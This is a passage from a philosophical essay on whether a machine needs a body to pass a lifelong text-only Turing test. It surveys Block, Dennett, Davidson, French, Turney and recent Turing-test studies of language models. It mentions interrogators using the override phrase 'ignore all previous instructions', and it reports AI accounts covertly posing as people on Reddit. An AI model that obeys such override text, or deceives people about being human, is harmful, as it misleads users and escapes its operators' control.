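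LLaMa's pass is not overwhelming, however. The undergraduates correctly chose the human over LLaMa in 59 of 108 games, which is consistent with guessing but also with a modest ability to spot the machine. LLaMa scored 56 per cent in both five-minute and fifteen-minute games, but only Prolific volunteers took part in the fifteen-minute study, and against Prolific volunteers in five-minute games it scored 65 per cent. The drop from 65 to 56 per cent could easily be chance, but in the five-minute studies interrogators did do better against LLaMa in games that went on longer.

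Older models did worse. Jones and Bergen cite two earlier three-party tests in which interrogators picked out the machine more than 90 per cent of the time. Researchers who followed Turing's instructions more closely published another poor result in 2025. They set no time limit and had men imitate women as a benchmark, as in Turing's party game. Only one participant mistook the machine, GPT-4-Turbo, for the human. OpenAI released that model in 2023, so the result is out of date as a measure of what models can do. It still shows a need for caution about test methods, since unlimited time may have helped the judges as much as the older model did.

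*The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) criticises Jones and Bergen's judges instead. It points out that they got worse at detecting the machine as they played more rounds, when one would expect practice to help, and it recommends longer conversations, a quiz for judges beforehand and a bonus for right answers. The decline is less surprising given that nobody told the judges after each round whether they had been right. But untrained strangers who weren't paid for right answers are a weak substitute for the smart and determined judge Kapor had in mind.

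### What the judges asked

Kapor and Harnad both expected questions about the physical world to expose a machine, but few of Jones and Bergen's interrogators asked any. In 61 per cent of games they made small talk about the witness's day or job, and in half they asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. They tested the witness's awareness of its situation, such as the weather or what was on the screen, in 13 per cent of games, and knowledge and reasoning, including current events, in 12 per cent.

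Questions about the weather and human experiences were among the least effective. Interrogators did best when they typed nonsense or tried a standard trick for derailing language models, such as telling the witness to ignore all previous instructions. Jones and Bergen suggest that training text contains so much about being in love or feeling the wind on one's face that models can easily imitate such answers. They also warn that the interrogators who tried the derailing tricks may have been better judges to begin with.

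These figures count against the idea that any question about the senses will expose a machine. They are weaker evidence about Harnad's version, which depends on close questioning. An interrogator with time for about eight messages can ask what the wind feels like, but has little room to follow up by asking what it does to an open umbrella, which way you would turn, and what your other hand would be doing. No one gave the judges questions designed to catch a machine that has never lived in the world, such as the questions about unconscious associations that Robert French proposed in 1990.

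Judges who share a physical skill have done better. Segersven and Arminen (2025), in *Can a machine talk the talk though not climb the rock?*, had rock climbers try to tell a fellow climber from ChatGPT-4 by asking any questions they liked. The model passed as a climber in several areas of conversation and failed only on experience, especially bodily experience. It handled the slang and the facts but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. Of all the tests with human judges, this one comes closest to what Kapor predicted. However, it was a pilot study, and ChatGPT-4 dates from 2023.

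In May 2026 a newer model, ChatGPT 5.2, had more success with judges in Finland. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, had expected it to fail because Finnish text is scarce and everyday spoken Finnish differs a good deal from the written language. Each of the 36 participants sent questions to another participant and to the model, compared the two answers and said which was the human's, and then gave a final verdict. Seventeen final verdicts were right, sixteen were wrong and three judges were undecided.

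Segersven and Henttonen also sorted the 178 judgements by the kind of evidence the judge relied on. In fourteen, or 8 per cent, the judge looked for signs that the respondent had a body, senses and a physical location. These judgements were right as often as they were wrong. Fourteen is too few to show that such evidence is useless, but it clearly gave no great advantage. Judges did worst when they relied on language. They took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human author in 23 cases and were right in only two. In most of the others, the model had written the colloquial answer.

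In the Finnish study, the model wrote most of its own persona. This bears on a doubt Bergen raised after the American studies, when he said in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that models could appear human but might be less able to work out what that would take. Segersven and Henttonen described the experiment to the model and asked it to suggest a prompt. It proposed a Finn of 18 to 35 who types quickly on a phone, forgets details and sometimes dodges a question. The experimenters added only an instruction to match the length of the human's answer, which removed one clue and may have helped the model.

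### Longer acquaintance

The Finnish games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes, but each judge also had to answer someone else's questions, and the average judge asked only about five. The games were therefore less like the two-hour interviews in Kurzweil and Kapor's bet than their length suggests. With 36 final verdicts, the study could also have missed a fair amount of skill among the judges. It does show that a model can do well when judges have time to think and can compare its answers with a person's.

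More text doesn't always help people spot a machine, either. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), people read group discussions in the style of social media and tried to identify the human ones. They did no better with longer discussions than with shorter ones. They had more trouble with Llama 3 70B, another text-only model from 2024, than with GPT-4o. But they could only read the discussions, and couldn't ask questions or follow up on a remark that seemed strange.

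AI accounts on social media have posed as people for much longer. In April 2025 the moderators of r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite strangers to change their minds, revealed that researchers at the University of Zurich had run AI accounts there for months without telling users. The accounts had posted more than a thousand comments, some in the voice of invented people such as a trauma counsellor. The deception lasted months, but Harnad's pen pal has to satisfy the same person year after year, whereas most of the forum's users read only a comment or two from any one account and had no particular reason to suspect it.

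Friends are harder to fool than strangers because they know the person being impersonated. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built to impersonate one of the paper's authors, using ten years of that author's private messages. Twenty friends and colleagues served as interrogators. In ten rounds, the system competed with another friend who was also pretending to be the author, and the interrogator chose the system as the real one seven times. In twenty rounds, it competed with the actual author, and the interrogator chose the author thirteen times. With so few rounds, neither result differs reliably from chance.

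The rules helped the impersonators, though. A round lasted ten minutes at most, and the players had to discuss a set problem, such as how to get a baby elephant off the roof of a skyscraper. They could not ask questions such as what one friend had given another for a birthday. A real friend would ask that, and a machine would need the right memory to answer. Wellyanto and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment based on a volunteer's message archive. Acquaintances ranked possible replies by how likely the volunteer was to have written them. The imitations did far better with strangers than with acquaintances.

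### Could anyone run the lifelong test?

A small risk of exposure in each conversation adds up over a lifetime. If each conversation carries an independent 1 per cent chance of exposing the machine, its chance of going undetected through 300 conversations is 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 5 per cent, and half of all such machines would be caught within 69 conversations. A pen pal who writes every week for fifty years sends about 2,600 letters. To have a 95 per cent chance of getting through all of them undetected, the machine would need a risk of about 1 in 50,000 per letter.

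Fifteen-minute tests with a few hundred games cannot detect a risk as small as 1 in 50,000. If a machine gets through *n* independent conversations without being caught, a common rule of thumb gives 95 per cent confidence that its risk of being caught per conversation is below about 3/*n*. Showing that the risk is below 1 in 50,000 would therefore take about 150,000 conversations without the machine being caught once.

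The assumption of independence matters too. If half the machines were never caught and the other half ran a 2 per cent risk each time, the average risk at the start would still be 1 per cent, but about half the machines would survive 300 conversations. The risk may also change as a correspondence goes on. Three hundred letters contain 44,850 pairs that might contradict each other, so a forgetful machine's risk would grow every year. But a correspondent who has come to like a pen pal may stop looking for mistakes.

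Small clues can also add up to expose a machine that makes no obvious mistake. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) describes Turing's interrogator as having to decide whether her evidence lets her reliably tell the correspondents apart. The undergraduates who faced LLaMa were right about 55 per cent of the time, which is close to chance. But if a judge's true accuracy were 55 per cent and she could make 300 independent judgements about the same two correspondents, going with the majority would give her the right answer about 95 per cent of the time.

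Slight differences of this kind exist. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) gave language models pairs of dialogues, one between two people and one between a person and a machine, and asked which was which. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, was right 78 per cent of the time. The machine's half of a conversation therefore contains clues, even where most human readers would miss them. Harnad's criterion allows anyone to be the correspondent, presumably including someone who runs old letters through a detector.

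People might fail too if the standard is "never gives grounds for suspicion". If human pen pals were wrongly suspected in 1 per cent of conversations, about 95 per cent of them would also fail within 300 conversations. The criterion therefore makes sense only as a comparison. The machine should be suspected no more often than a person would be by the same correspondents over the same period.

Researchers could partly test it in that form. Copies of one model could write to thousands of people at once, alongside thousands of human pen pals, and the experimenters could record how often people suspected each kind of being a machine over the months. That would test the breadth Harnad wants, but finding out whether a single friendship would last forty years would take that long. Commercial models are withdrawn much sooner. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 before Jones and Bergen could run their fifteen-minute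 study, so they used GPT-5 instead. To keep one correspondent going for decades, researchers would have to move its memories and writing style from model to model.

So nobody can confirm a lifelong pass within a normal research career, but a failure could turn up in the first week. No existing success can therefore refute Harnad's necessity claim outright. But the lack of a refutation is only weak support for it, since nobody has yet run the test that could refute it. Researchers can still look at how machines fail as the tests get longer, and whether a body would have prevented those failures.

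### Memory, style or a missing body

LLaMa had the same training and the same lack of a body under both of Jones and Bergen's prompts, yet the persona prompt raised its success rate from 38 to 56 per cent. This comparison comes close to isolating the effect of the prompt, and it shows that at least some of the failures under the basic prompt were failures of manner, which a paragraph of instructions could correct. The interrogators' explanations fit this, since they mentioned the witness's style of writing in 27 per cent of verdicts and the flow of the conversation in 23 per cent. Their verdicts were most accurate when they noticed how a witness handled questions, or when they took ignorance as a sign of being human. A machine can therefore be identified because it knows too much, which is very different from the reason Kapor gave.

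Memory is the most likely weakness over longer periods. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time, so a system that corresponds for years has to store old letters and find the relevant ones. If it misses the letter about your sister's divorce, it may ask how her husband is. A robot that stored and retrieved letters the same way would make the same mistake. Human pen pals forget things too, but they tend to forget details rather than major events like a divorce.

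If a model made mistakes because it lacked a body, they should cluster around subjects such as balance, grip, pain or the layout of a room, and they could appear as easily in the first letter as in the five-hundredth. Mistakes of memory would turn up on any subject and become more frequent as the correspondence grew. An experimenter with the transcripts could tell the two kinds apart, especially by giving the same model a better memory and seeing which mistakes remained, since better memory would not fix those caused by lacking a body.

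Only the climbers' test has produced the pattern that the necessity claim predicts, in which the model could talk about climbing but not about what it is like to climb. But it is unclear whether ChatGPT-4 failed because it had never been frightened on a rock face or because, in 2023, it tended to write about fear in the style of a safety leaflet. Repeating the test with the same judges and a newer model given a climber's persona would help to decide between these explanations.

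## What kind of body, and what kind of necessity

If a newer model also failed the climbers' test, someone who accepts the necessity claim would still have to say what it lacked. A camera and a pair of arms might have helped, but so might a childhood spent falling out of trees, and engineers could supply either without the other. To say that a machine "needs sensorimotor capacity" could mean any of four things:

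- It needs a connected body, with sensors and limbs that work while it takes the test.
- It needs a bodily past, in which it perceived and acted in the world.
- It needs latent control, meaning internal mechanisms that could run a body if someone connected one.
- It needs full T3 performance, the ability to do everything in the world that people can do.

A connected body and a bodily past are not enough for T3 performance, since a robot vacuum cleaner has both and falls far short of it. T3 performance might also be possible without a bodily past, for example in a robot that somebody switched on for the first time this morning.

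"Necessary" is just as ambiguous. A requirement is logically necessary if the idea of a machine passing T2 without it is incoherent. It is physically necessary if the laws of nature rule such a machine out, and practically necessary if nobody could build one with the knowledge, time and money that people might realistically have. Anything logically necessary is also physically and practically necessary, but not the other way round. A far-fetched counterexample can therefore refute the logical claim without refuting the practical one, while a machine that somebody has built would refute all three. Harnad calls his claim an empirical hypothesis, so he doesn't need to show logical necessity.

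### A table of every sensible conversation

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block describes a machine that could pass the verbal test with no body, no past and almost no machinery. A typist can produce only a finite number of strings of sentences in an hour. Block imagines a huge team of programmers listing every string that reads as a conversation in which at least one party makes sense. To keep that party's personality consistent, they might write its lines as Block's Aunt Bertha would. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds all the strings that begin with it, picks one at random and types the second sentence in that string. When the judge answers, the machine finds the strings that begin with those three sentences and types the fourth sentence from one of them. It repeats this process until the hour is up.

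Block was attacking the idea that intelligence is simply the capacity to respond sensibly. He thinks his machine has "the intelligence of a toaster" and credits any wit it shows to its programmers. But the necessity claim concerns only what the machine can write. If a judge asks how it feels when a wet glass starts to slip, the machine will answer as well as Aunt Bertha, because somebody has written her answer down. The programmers have hands, so the machine arguably depends on their bodily past, but Block points out that the strings could, logically, have come into existence by themselves. If that is coherent, none of the four requirements is logically necessary.

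The lifelong criterion doesn't change this. Block considers the objection that his programmers must know the length of the test in advance. He replies that few people could last through a ninety-year Turing test and nobody could last through a five-hundred-year one. The programmers need only list enough conversation to outlast a human life. They could handle current events by having the machine imitate a Robinson Crusoe who has heard no news for twenty-five years, or by updating the machine from time to time.

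The table is too large to build physically. Block uses the psychologist George Miller's estimate that English has about 10<sup>30</sup> grammatical sentences of twenty words. He arbitrarily supposes that 10<sup>15</sup> of them make sense, and he allows 100 sentences for an hour's conversation, which gives 10<sup>1500</sup> strings. He also describes a branching version that stores only one reply to each thing the judge might say. If half the sentences are the judge's, this version needs about 10<sup>750</sup> branches, far more than the roughly 10<sup>80</sup> atoms in the observable universe. For a pen pal who receives a ten-sentence letter every week for fifty years, the number rises to about 10<sup>390,000</sup>.

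Block answers that his argument requires only logical possibility. He adds that if matter somewhere is infinitely divisible, the tapes might even fit in a head-sized space. But the table's size matters for an empirical claim like Harnad's, because any candidate that can exist must produce its replies from something vastly smaller than a list of them. Block suggests some economies, such as keeping to the 850 words of Basic English or adding the kind of tricks ELIZA used, but admits that they only postpone the explosion in the table's size. A compact system might or might not need machinery that could also run a body. The table can't settle this, because it avoids the need for such machinery by being impossibly large.

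Block's method would also work for a robot. If its sensors divide their input into small enough steps, like the dots in a newspaper picture, the robot can receive only a finite number of signal sequences in a given time, and programmers could list a movement for each. The robot would then pass T3 by looking up its movements, so Harnad's harder test is no better protected against this trick, at least as a matter of logic.

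### Removing the body

Suppose engineers build a robot that passes T3, and it emails you every week for ten years. They then remove its head and limbs but leave its computer running and connected to email. Would you notice any difference in its next email?

Whether a robot's computer could keep writing messages after losing its body depends partly on the robot's design. In "Where Am I?", the philosopher Daniel Dennett tells a story in which his brain sits in a tank and controls his body by radio. When he switches the link off, he collapses, groggy and nauseated. A robot that relied on constant signals from its joints might also break down when they stopped. But engineers could send substitute signals imitating a body resting in bed. If these matched the signals from a real body, the computer would behave just as it would with its body in bed, and that could include writing messages.

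If a computer removed from a T3 robot can still write a convincing letter, though it can no longer pick up a cup, then neither a connected body nor full T3 performance is physically necessary to pass the text-only test. Neither would be practically necessary if someone could build a T3 robot, because they could also remove its computer. If nobody can build one, the example doesn't establish whether either is necessary in practice.

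The letters might get worse over the years. The computer could no longer go for a walk and tell you about it, so it would have to invent walks or say it had been in an accident. It could still remember how a mattress bends on a staircase, but it would know new tools and foods only from reading about them.

Harnad can accept all this. The computer on the shelf is almost exactly the disconnected robot he imagined in 1989. In 1994, explaining why Searle could not stand in for a robot that sees, he wrote that someone who implements only the part of a robot behind its sensors isn't being the whole system, and "all bets are off". That remark seems less accommodating, but he was not predicting that the robot's letters would get worse.

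Harnad's most careful wording, in a footnote to the 2001 paper, is that only a candidate with the capacity to pass T3 will have the capacity to pass T2. Block says that a paralysed person or a brain in a vat keeps the capacity to respond sensibly and lacks only the means to exercise it. In that sense, the computer on the shelf still has the capacity to pass T3. So Harnad's claim can still be true of a machine that has lost its body, as long as "capacity" refers to latent control.

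Latent control is hard to define because it depends on how much help the engineers may give when they connect the body. If they may add software that describes the scene in words and turns a written reply such as "pick up the cup" into a smooth movement, almost anything that can converse can run a body, but the added software supplies the skill. Engineers have built robots in roughly this way, with a language model choosing each step in words and separate programs moving the arm. If the engineers may instead let the candidate practise for several years, any sufficiently general learning system would qualify, including one that has not yet learned anything.

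The requirement is clearest and strictest if the engineers may add only sensors, motors and the converters that link them to the computer, and the machine must then use them immediately. LLaMa, the text-only model that passed the fifteen-minute test, would almost certainly fail, because it produces pieces of words and has never learned which signals move a hand. Strict latent control is therefore not necessary to pass a fifteen-minute test, though it might be necessary to pass one that lasts a lifetime.

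### Copying the robot's state

Before taking the robot apart, the engineers might copy its program and memory to a server that has never had a body. If the copy is exact and receives the same letters, it will write the replies the original would have written, except where random choices differ.

The server has no bodily past of its own, but its state comes from a robot that had one. Harnad discusses a similar case in the 2001 paper, in which a pen pal's code moves to a different computer every day. He expects people would still hesitate to switch it off, presumably because they would regard it as the same friend. If a past can be passed on in this way, the candidate only needs an ancestor that once had a body.

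The engineers could in principle go further and write the same state from scratch, without any robot having lived through the events it records. A computer's next output depends on its present state and its input, regardless of how it reached that state. This server would therefore send the same letters, including memories of events that never happened. So a bodily past is not physically necessary. It may still be practically necessary, if the only feasible way to get the state right is to let something live through the years that produce it.

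Dennett (1994), in *Consciousness in Human and Robot Minds*, argues that a robot may need a bodily past in practice but not in principle, although he is asking how to make a robot conscious, not how to make it pass a text-only Turing test. He ridicules the idea that an atom-for-atom duplicate of a person would lack something because nobody gave birth to it. But he thinks a long infancy may be the only practical way to give a robot everything it needs. He compares this to making the film *Schindler's List*. Each frame is a grid of grey dots that a computer could in principle produce without any actors, but it was far easier for Steven Spielberg to film actors and let them supply the detail.

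At the time, Dennett was working with the team behind Cog, a humanoid robot at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that had arms and camera eyes but no legs. The team wanted Cog to learn from experience as a child does, and planned to copy whatever it learned directly into its successor, Cog-II. Dennett thought that a machine would need millions of facts about the world to deal with people on human terms. In his view, either programmers could enter these facts by hand, as Douglas Lenat's CYC project was doing, or the machine could pick them up by acting in the real world.

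Cog never learned to converse. Language models acquired much of the knowledge Dennett had in mind by training on what people had written, a route he left out. Something similar happened with his film example. Software can now generate realistic footage without actors, but only because engineers trained it on a great deal of film that people had shot.

Dennett also trusted the verbal test more than Harnad did. In *Can Machines Think?*, an essay first published in 1985, Dennett (2004) argues that people underestimate the task by orders of magnitude and that a computer is unlikely ever to pass. According to Firschein's (1986) summary in *Turing Tests*, he concluded that the unrestricted test is "plenty strong if well used". If that is right, and a candidate with no history of living in a body would lack something that matters to conversation, a good judge should be able to find the gap by asking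 questions.

The philosopher Donald Davidson (1990), in *Turing's test*, thinks a history is necessary for a different reason. He argues that a machine's typed answers can't show that it means anything by them. To interpret a speaker, an interpreter has to see what in their shared surroundings causes the speaker's responses, and Turing's setup hides this. Davidson also holds that a speaker can mean something only if it has a history of dealing with objects and other people. *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* sets out his underlying view that the most basic beliefs are about the things that cause them. To pick out the right cause from the many that any belief has, Davidson appeals to what he calls triangulation, in which two creatures respond to the same object and to each other.

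On Davidson's view, then, a machine needs a past to mean anything by its words, but it might pass T2 without one. He had already described such a case in 1987, in which lightning strikes a dead tree and, by coincidence, turns it into an exact replica of him. The replica moves into his house and seems to write philosophy, and his friends notice no difference. Davidson denied that it would mean anything by its words, because it had never learned them.

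*Davidson on Turing (2005)* accepts part of this. John can think about Bob partly because Bob has affected him, and an exact double of John who had met a double of Bob would be thinking about a different man. But the paper denies that a thinker needs causal ties to its surroundings to be rational at all. The disagreement doesn't affect T2, because the replica's letters would be as good as Davidson's own.

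### A simulated robot in a simulated world

The engineers could also simulate the robot's body and surroundings on the server. Harnad concedes this is possible in principle, and he counts emailing the simulated robot as T2, not T3. So a system could pass T2 without full T3 performance. Again, the claim holds only for latent control, which the simulated robot would have if the simulation were accurate enough for its controller to work in a real body.

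If that controller is an ordinary digital program, the server can run the same program and simulate only the body and the world. Harnad expects a successful robot to have analogue parts as well, which the server would have to approximate. Small errors wouldn't matter much, because the letters only have to be ones that a person might write and need not match what a particular robot would have written.

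Block describes an extreme simulation, in which a computer tracks every particle in your body, assuming Newtonian mechanics, and works out what your fingers would type. He notes that this machine has an advantage over his table, because if it could simulate you for an hour, it might continue for a decade with the same equipment. The table multiplies in size with every sentence the judge may add, while a simulation mostly has to run longer. Tracking the roughly 10<sup>28</sup> atoms in a human body is far beyond any engineer, but that number is tiny beside 10<sup>750</sup>, and a useful simulation would need far less detail.

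A sealed simulation would soon diverge from the real world, though. Even if a simulated Melbourne began as a perfect copy of the real one, its weather would differ within weeks, and eventually so would its football results and prime ministers. A pen pal living there would do worse than one who knew no current events, because it would describe in detail events that never happened in the real city, such as a cup final.

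The engineers could deliver real newspapers to the simulated house, but then the pen pal might read that its street had flooded while looking out at a dry road. The engineers would have to keep updating the simulated world to match the news, or move the pen pal somewhere the news rarely reaches, like Crusoe's island. The computer on the shelf has less trouble because it has no simulated surroundings to contradict what it reads.

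Harnad's example of the news is partly right. A machine that from the first day receives only its friend's letters could keep up with events for a lifetime only if its friend reported them all or it guessed extraordinarily well. But newspapers would give it the news that the letters leave out.

### What Harnad can still claim

With these concessions, Harnad could still claim that nobody will achieve lifelong conversation without first building or raising something that deals with the real world. He could also make a claim about the finished system, that any system that passes will have latent control, whether or not its makers intended it. If a network trained only on text passed, and could use a body as soon as engineers connected one, the claim about construction would be false but the claim about latent control could still be true.

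The claim about construction has some support. Harnad pointed out how little roboticists had gained from virtual worlds, and Dennett suspected that designers who avoid the real world tend to overlook the hardest problems. Part of that case is now out of date, because engineers routinely train robots to walk and grasp in simulation and then transfer the skill to real machines. Still, a floor is much easier to simulate than a city like Melbourne, and the engineers can check their work on a real floor. Systems that learn from text are a greater challenge to the claim, because their makers need neither a robot nor a simulated world.

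Neither the copied state nor the simulated robot can test the claim about latent control, because both have latent control. The best argument for the claim starts from the size of Block's table. A system too small to store its answers has to generate them, and modeling how hands and glasses behave may be a compact way to generate good answers about slipping glasses. Such a model might also help the system control a hand.

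But writing a letter requires far less detail about movement than controlling a limb does. When a glass starts to slip, a person's grip tightens within about a tenth of a second, by an amount that suits the glass's weight and wetness. A correspondent can't expose a machine by asking for the exact force, because people don't know it either. A system might therefore write about glasses as well as anyone and still be unable to hold one. So strict latent control seems to be more than conversation requires. A lifetime of letters may well require detailed knowledge of what bodies can do, but having that knowledge is not the same as being able to control a body.

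The table lists the four requirements and the case that counts most against each version.

| Requirement | Logically necessary? | Physically necessary? | Practically necessary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connected body | No: lookup table | No: removed body with substitute signals | No, if anyone can build a T3 robot: removed body, with news as text |
| Bodily past | No: lookup table | No: same state written from scratch | Open, though a copied state can inherit another machine's past |
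| Latent control | No: lookup table | Open: the lookup table is too large to exist | Not for fifteen minutes (LLaMa); open for a lifetime |
| Full T3 performance | No: lookup table | No: removed body, simulated robot | Not during the test, if anyone can build a T3 robot; open as a stage in construction |

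## Questions about sensation and bodily experience

The cognitive scientist Robert French argued in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990) that a machine could pass the verbal test only if it had experienced the world as people do. Typed questions would be enough for a judge to detect a machine that lacked this experience, as long as the questions drew on associations that people pick up by living in the world.

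French meant this as a criticism of the test. He agreed with Turing that a machine that passed would be intelligent, but he thought the test would reject any intelligence that was not human. He imagined an island where the only flying animals are seagulls, and where two philosophers will certify that a thing flies only if they cannot tell it from a seagull on a radar screen. Helicopters and hummingbirds would fail this test.

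French's requirement is stricter than Harnad's, because the machine needs past bodily experience as well as the right capacities. He thought it theoretically possible to build a machine that could fall off bicycles, smell sewage and taste strawberries, but he did not expect one in the foreseeable future.

### French's questions

French called a question subcognitive if the answer reveals something about a person's unconscious thinking. He had in mind a network of strong and weak associations among concepts, in which thinking of one concept partly activates others. Psychologists can measure some of these links. When people have to decide quickly whether a string of letters is a word, they recognise "butter" faster after seeing "bread" than after seeing "dog". A judge could record such reaction times from a group of people, give both candidates the same task the next day, and pick as the human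 the one whose times look more like the group's.

Reaction times mean little in an exchange of letters, but most of French's questions need only a typed answer. In 1990 he suggested asking for ratings from 0 to 10 of how well one thing would serve as another, or how plausible a made-up name would be. His examples include:

- "Flugly" as the name of a child's teddy bear, or as the surname of a glamorous film star
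- "Flugblogs" as a breakfast cereal, or as air-filled bags for walking on water
- dry leaves as hiding places
- grand pianos as wheelbarrows
- purses as weapons.

French (2000), in *Peeking behind the screen*, added questions about sensation. He would ask the candidates to rate the smell of a wet bath towel, a hospital corridor and burning rubber. He would also ask whether a mouthful of Coca-Cola feels more like a slap on the backside, a mouthful of cold soup or a foot waking up after being asleep. Everyone he had asked chose the foot without hesitation, though none had thought about it before.

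"Flugly" is also an invented word. French explains that its sound activates "ugly", but also "cuddly" and "snugly", and that each of these brings further associations. Ugliness is endearing in a teddy bear, as it is in the story of the Ugly Duckling, but not in the name of a film star. People feel the result of this competition between associations without being able to say how they reached it. French thought that programmers could not supply the answers in advance, because people can invent endless names and compare endless pairs of things. Dictionaries also leave out everyday knowledge, such as the fact that children hide in piles of leaves.

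The judge would first put a long list of such questions to a large sample of people from the human candidate's culture. Their answers make up what French calls the human subcognitive profile. She then asks both candidates the same questions, and the one whose answers are statistically closer to the profile is the human.

French did not think anyone could ban these questions from the test, because ordinary questions about jokes, poems and advertising slogans depend on the same associations. Turing's own sample interrogation includes questions about the wording of a Shakespeare sonnet.

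He also thought that they made Harnad's T3 unnecessary. A person's associations depend on the body that acquired them. Someone with eyes on his knees, but otherwise like everyone else, would have had a very different experience of bicycles, long trousers and crowded corridors, and French expected the difference to show in his ratings. The judge can also propose small experiments. Press your palms together, fold down both middle fingers so that their knuckles touch, and then try to part the other fingertips one pair at a time. The ring fingers will not separate. Nobody would build this quirk into a robot's hand on purpose, so French argued that T2 already detects physical differences that have nothing to do with intelligence. (He took T3 to be a test that a machine would fail at once for looking wrong, which is not how Harnad defines it.)

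The finger experiment, unlike the ratings, favours a candidate with a working hand, because a person answers the question by trying it. But someone who has read about the trick can also answer it, and French's paper prints the answer along with the question. Rating dry leaves as hiding places draws on past experience, so a person could do it while lying paralysed in bed.

French accepted that his test would also reject many people, including those from other cultures and those with disabilities, because he only wanted to detect the computer. Rejecting them matters more for T2 as Harnad defines it, where the candidate has to be indistinguishable from a person but not from an average one. A machine could tell its correspondents that it had never had a sense of smell, as some people truthfully can, and the questions about the towel and the hospital corridor would then not help them identify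 it as a machine.

### Turney's search engine

The first serious attempt to answer French's questions by machine used a web search engine. In *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions* (2001), the computer scientist Peter Turney agreed with French that the Turing test demands too human a kind of intelligence, but disputed that a computer without a body must fail these questions. He had written a program that chose synonyms by checking which words appeared together on the web. It scored 74 per cent on 80 questions from a standard test of English as a foreign language, compared with an average of 64.5 per cent for applicants to American colleges from non-English-speaking countries.

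The program measures how strongly two words or phrases, A and B, go together:

score = log<sub>2</sub> [ p(A and B) / (p(A) × p(B)) ]

Here p(A) is the probability that A appears in a piece of text, and p(A and B) is the probability that both do. If the two are unrelated, the ratio is 1 and the score is zero. If they tend to appear together, the score is positive. When the program compares several candidates for B with the same A, neither the logarithm nor p(A) affects their order, so Turney could drop both and use p(A and B) / p(B). He estimated this with the search engine AltaVista, which covered about 350 million English web pages, by counting the pages that contained B and the pages where A appeared within ten words of B.

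French had asked how good banana peels, coconut shells and radios are as musical instruments. The table shows Turney's counts.

| B | Pages with B | Pages with "musical instruments" near B | Ratio | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banana peels | 2,998 | 1 | 0.00033 | 1 |
| Radios | 1,006,207 | 1,253 | 0.0012 | 4 |
| Coconut shells | 1,880 | 5 | 0.0027 | 10 |

To turn the ratios into ratings, Turney gave the lowest a 1 and the highest a 10 and placed the rest in proportion:

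rating = 1 + 9 × (ratio − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

For radios this comes to between 4 and 5, which he reported as 4. The order seems right, but the top mark for coconut shells is based on five web pages.

Other answers rested on even weaker evidence. Turney found too little on the web about "Flugly", so he searched for any capitalised word beginning with "Flu". The teddy bear scored 10, an accountant in a W. C. Fields film scored 2 and the film star scored 1, which is the order French had predicted. The only page to link such a word with a glamorous actress was about an advertising campaign by the National Fluid Milk Processors Promotion Board. For smells, the program looked for "nice" and "bad" near each phrase. Newly cut grass and freshly baked bread both scored 10 and the ocean scored 7. The wet bath towel and the hospital corridor scored 5, but only because the program found nothing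 and defaulted to the middle of the scale.

Turney allowed himself one attempt at each question so that he could not keep adjusting his searches until the answers looked right. An informal survey suggested that the answers were human-like, and he reported that French seemed to think so too. He admitted that a proper survey would have been more persuasive, but he thought he had shown that a computer without a body could answer such questions. A handful of ratings, some based on a single page, don't show that it could do so reliably. More importantly, he suggested that people's writing contains a great deal of subcognitive knowledge that nobody set out to record.

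### Lawyers, mothers and ministers

French and Labiouse (2001), in *Why co-occurrence information alone is not sufficient to answer subcognitive questions*, tried Turney's method on their own questions. They asked 26 American undergraduates to rate lawyers as horses, telephones, sharks, slimeballs and other things. The students gave their highest ratings to slimeballs, bastards, dogs and sharks. Turney's method gave slimeballs its lowest rating, 1.06, and gave kangaroos (1.17) and bastards (1.15) about the same rating.

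French and Labiouse then had the method rate twenty common first names, ten male and ten female, as names for a father and again as names for a mother. The two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.99, where 1 is perfect, and "John" came top in both. When it rated Jewish and Arab first names for an Israeli minister and a Palestinian minister, the correlation was 0.98. Texts that mention fathers usually mention mothers as well, and the method couldn't tell which names belonged to which. French and Labiouse suggested that it worked for synonyms because writers who don't want to repeat "blunder" soon write "mistake", which puts the two words close together. Hardly anyone writes about banana splits as medicine, but a person can rate the idea at once by remembering ice cream after a tonsil operation.

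These results count decisively against Turney's program, but they are weak evidence that a machine needs a body. People can learn that mothers are women, or that lawyers are the butt of a certain kind of joke, without smelling or lifting anything. The program failed because it counted which words appeared near each other and ignored how sentences related them. A program that took those relations into account could have avoided these mistakes using the same pages.

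French and Labiouse had another argument, which would also apply to better programs. The judge can try her questions on the program beforehand and keep only those it doesn't answer like a person. She can expose the machine as long as any failures are left. This strategy is fair under Harnad's criterion, which lets anyone be the correspondent. But the argument doesn't show that some failures will always remain, or that they will have anything to do with bodies.

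By 2012 French was much less sure that a computer would fail. He imagined a record of everything a person had said, heard, read and seen, along with similar records for millions of other people, with touch and smell eventually added. He asked whether it was so far-fetched that a machine able to analyse all this could build a network of associations human enough to pass the test. He also gave up the finger experiment, because somebody had probably described the result online or would after reading about it.

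On this view, a machine can rely on a record of other people's experience instead of having its own. But French was thinking of recordings of sights and sounds, and he did not say whether text alone would be enough.

### What text reveals about the senses

Language models made it possible to test that. The early results are dated but provide a baseline. In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) tested three OpenAI models, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They described pairs of stimuli in text, using web colour codes for colours, for example, and asked each model how similar the two would seem. The prompt included three example pairs with people's ratings. They averaged ten answers for each pair and compared the averages with those of people who had seen, heard or tasted the stimuli.

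| Stimuli | Model | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch | GPT-4 | 0.92 |
| Loudness | GPT-3.5 | 0.89 |
| Colour | GPT-4 | 0.89 |
| Spoken consonants | GPT-4 | 0.57 |
| Taste | GPT-3.5 | 0.54 |
| Timbre of instruments | GPT-3.5 | 0.42 |

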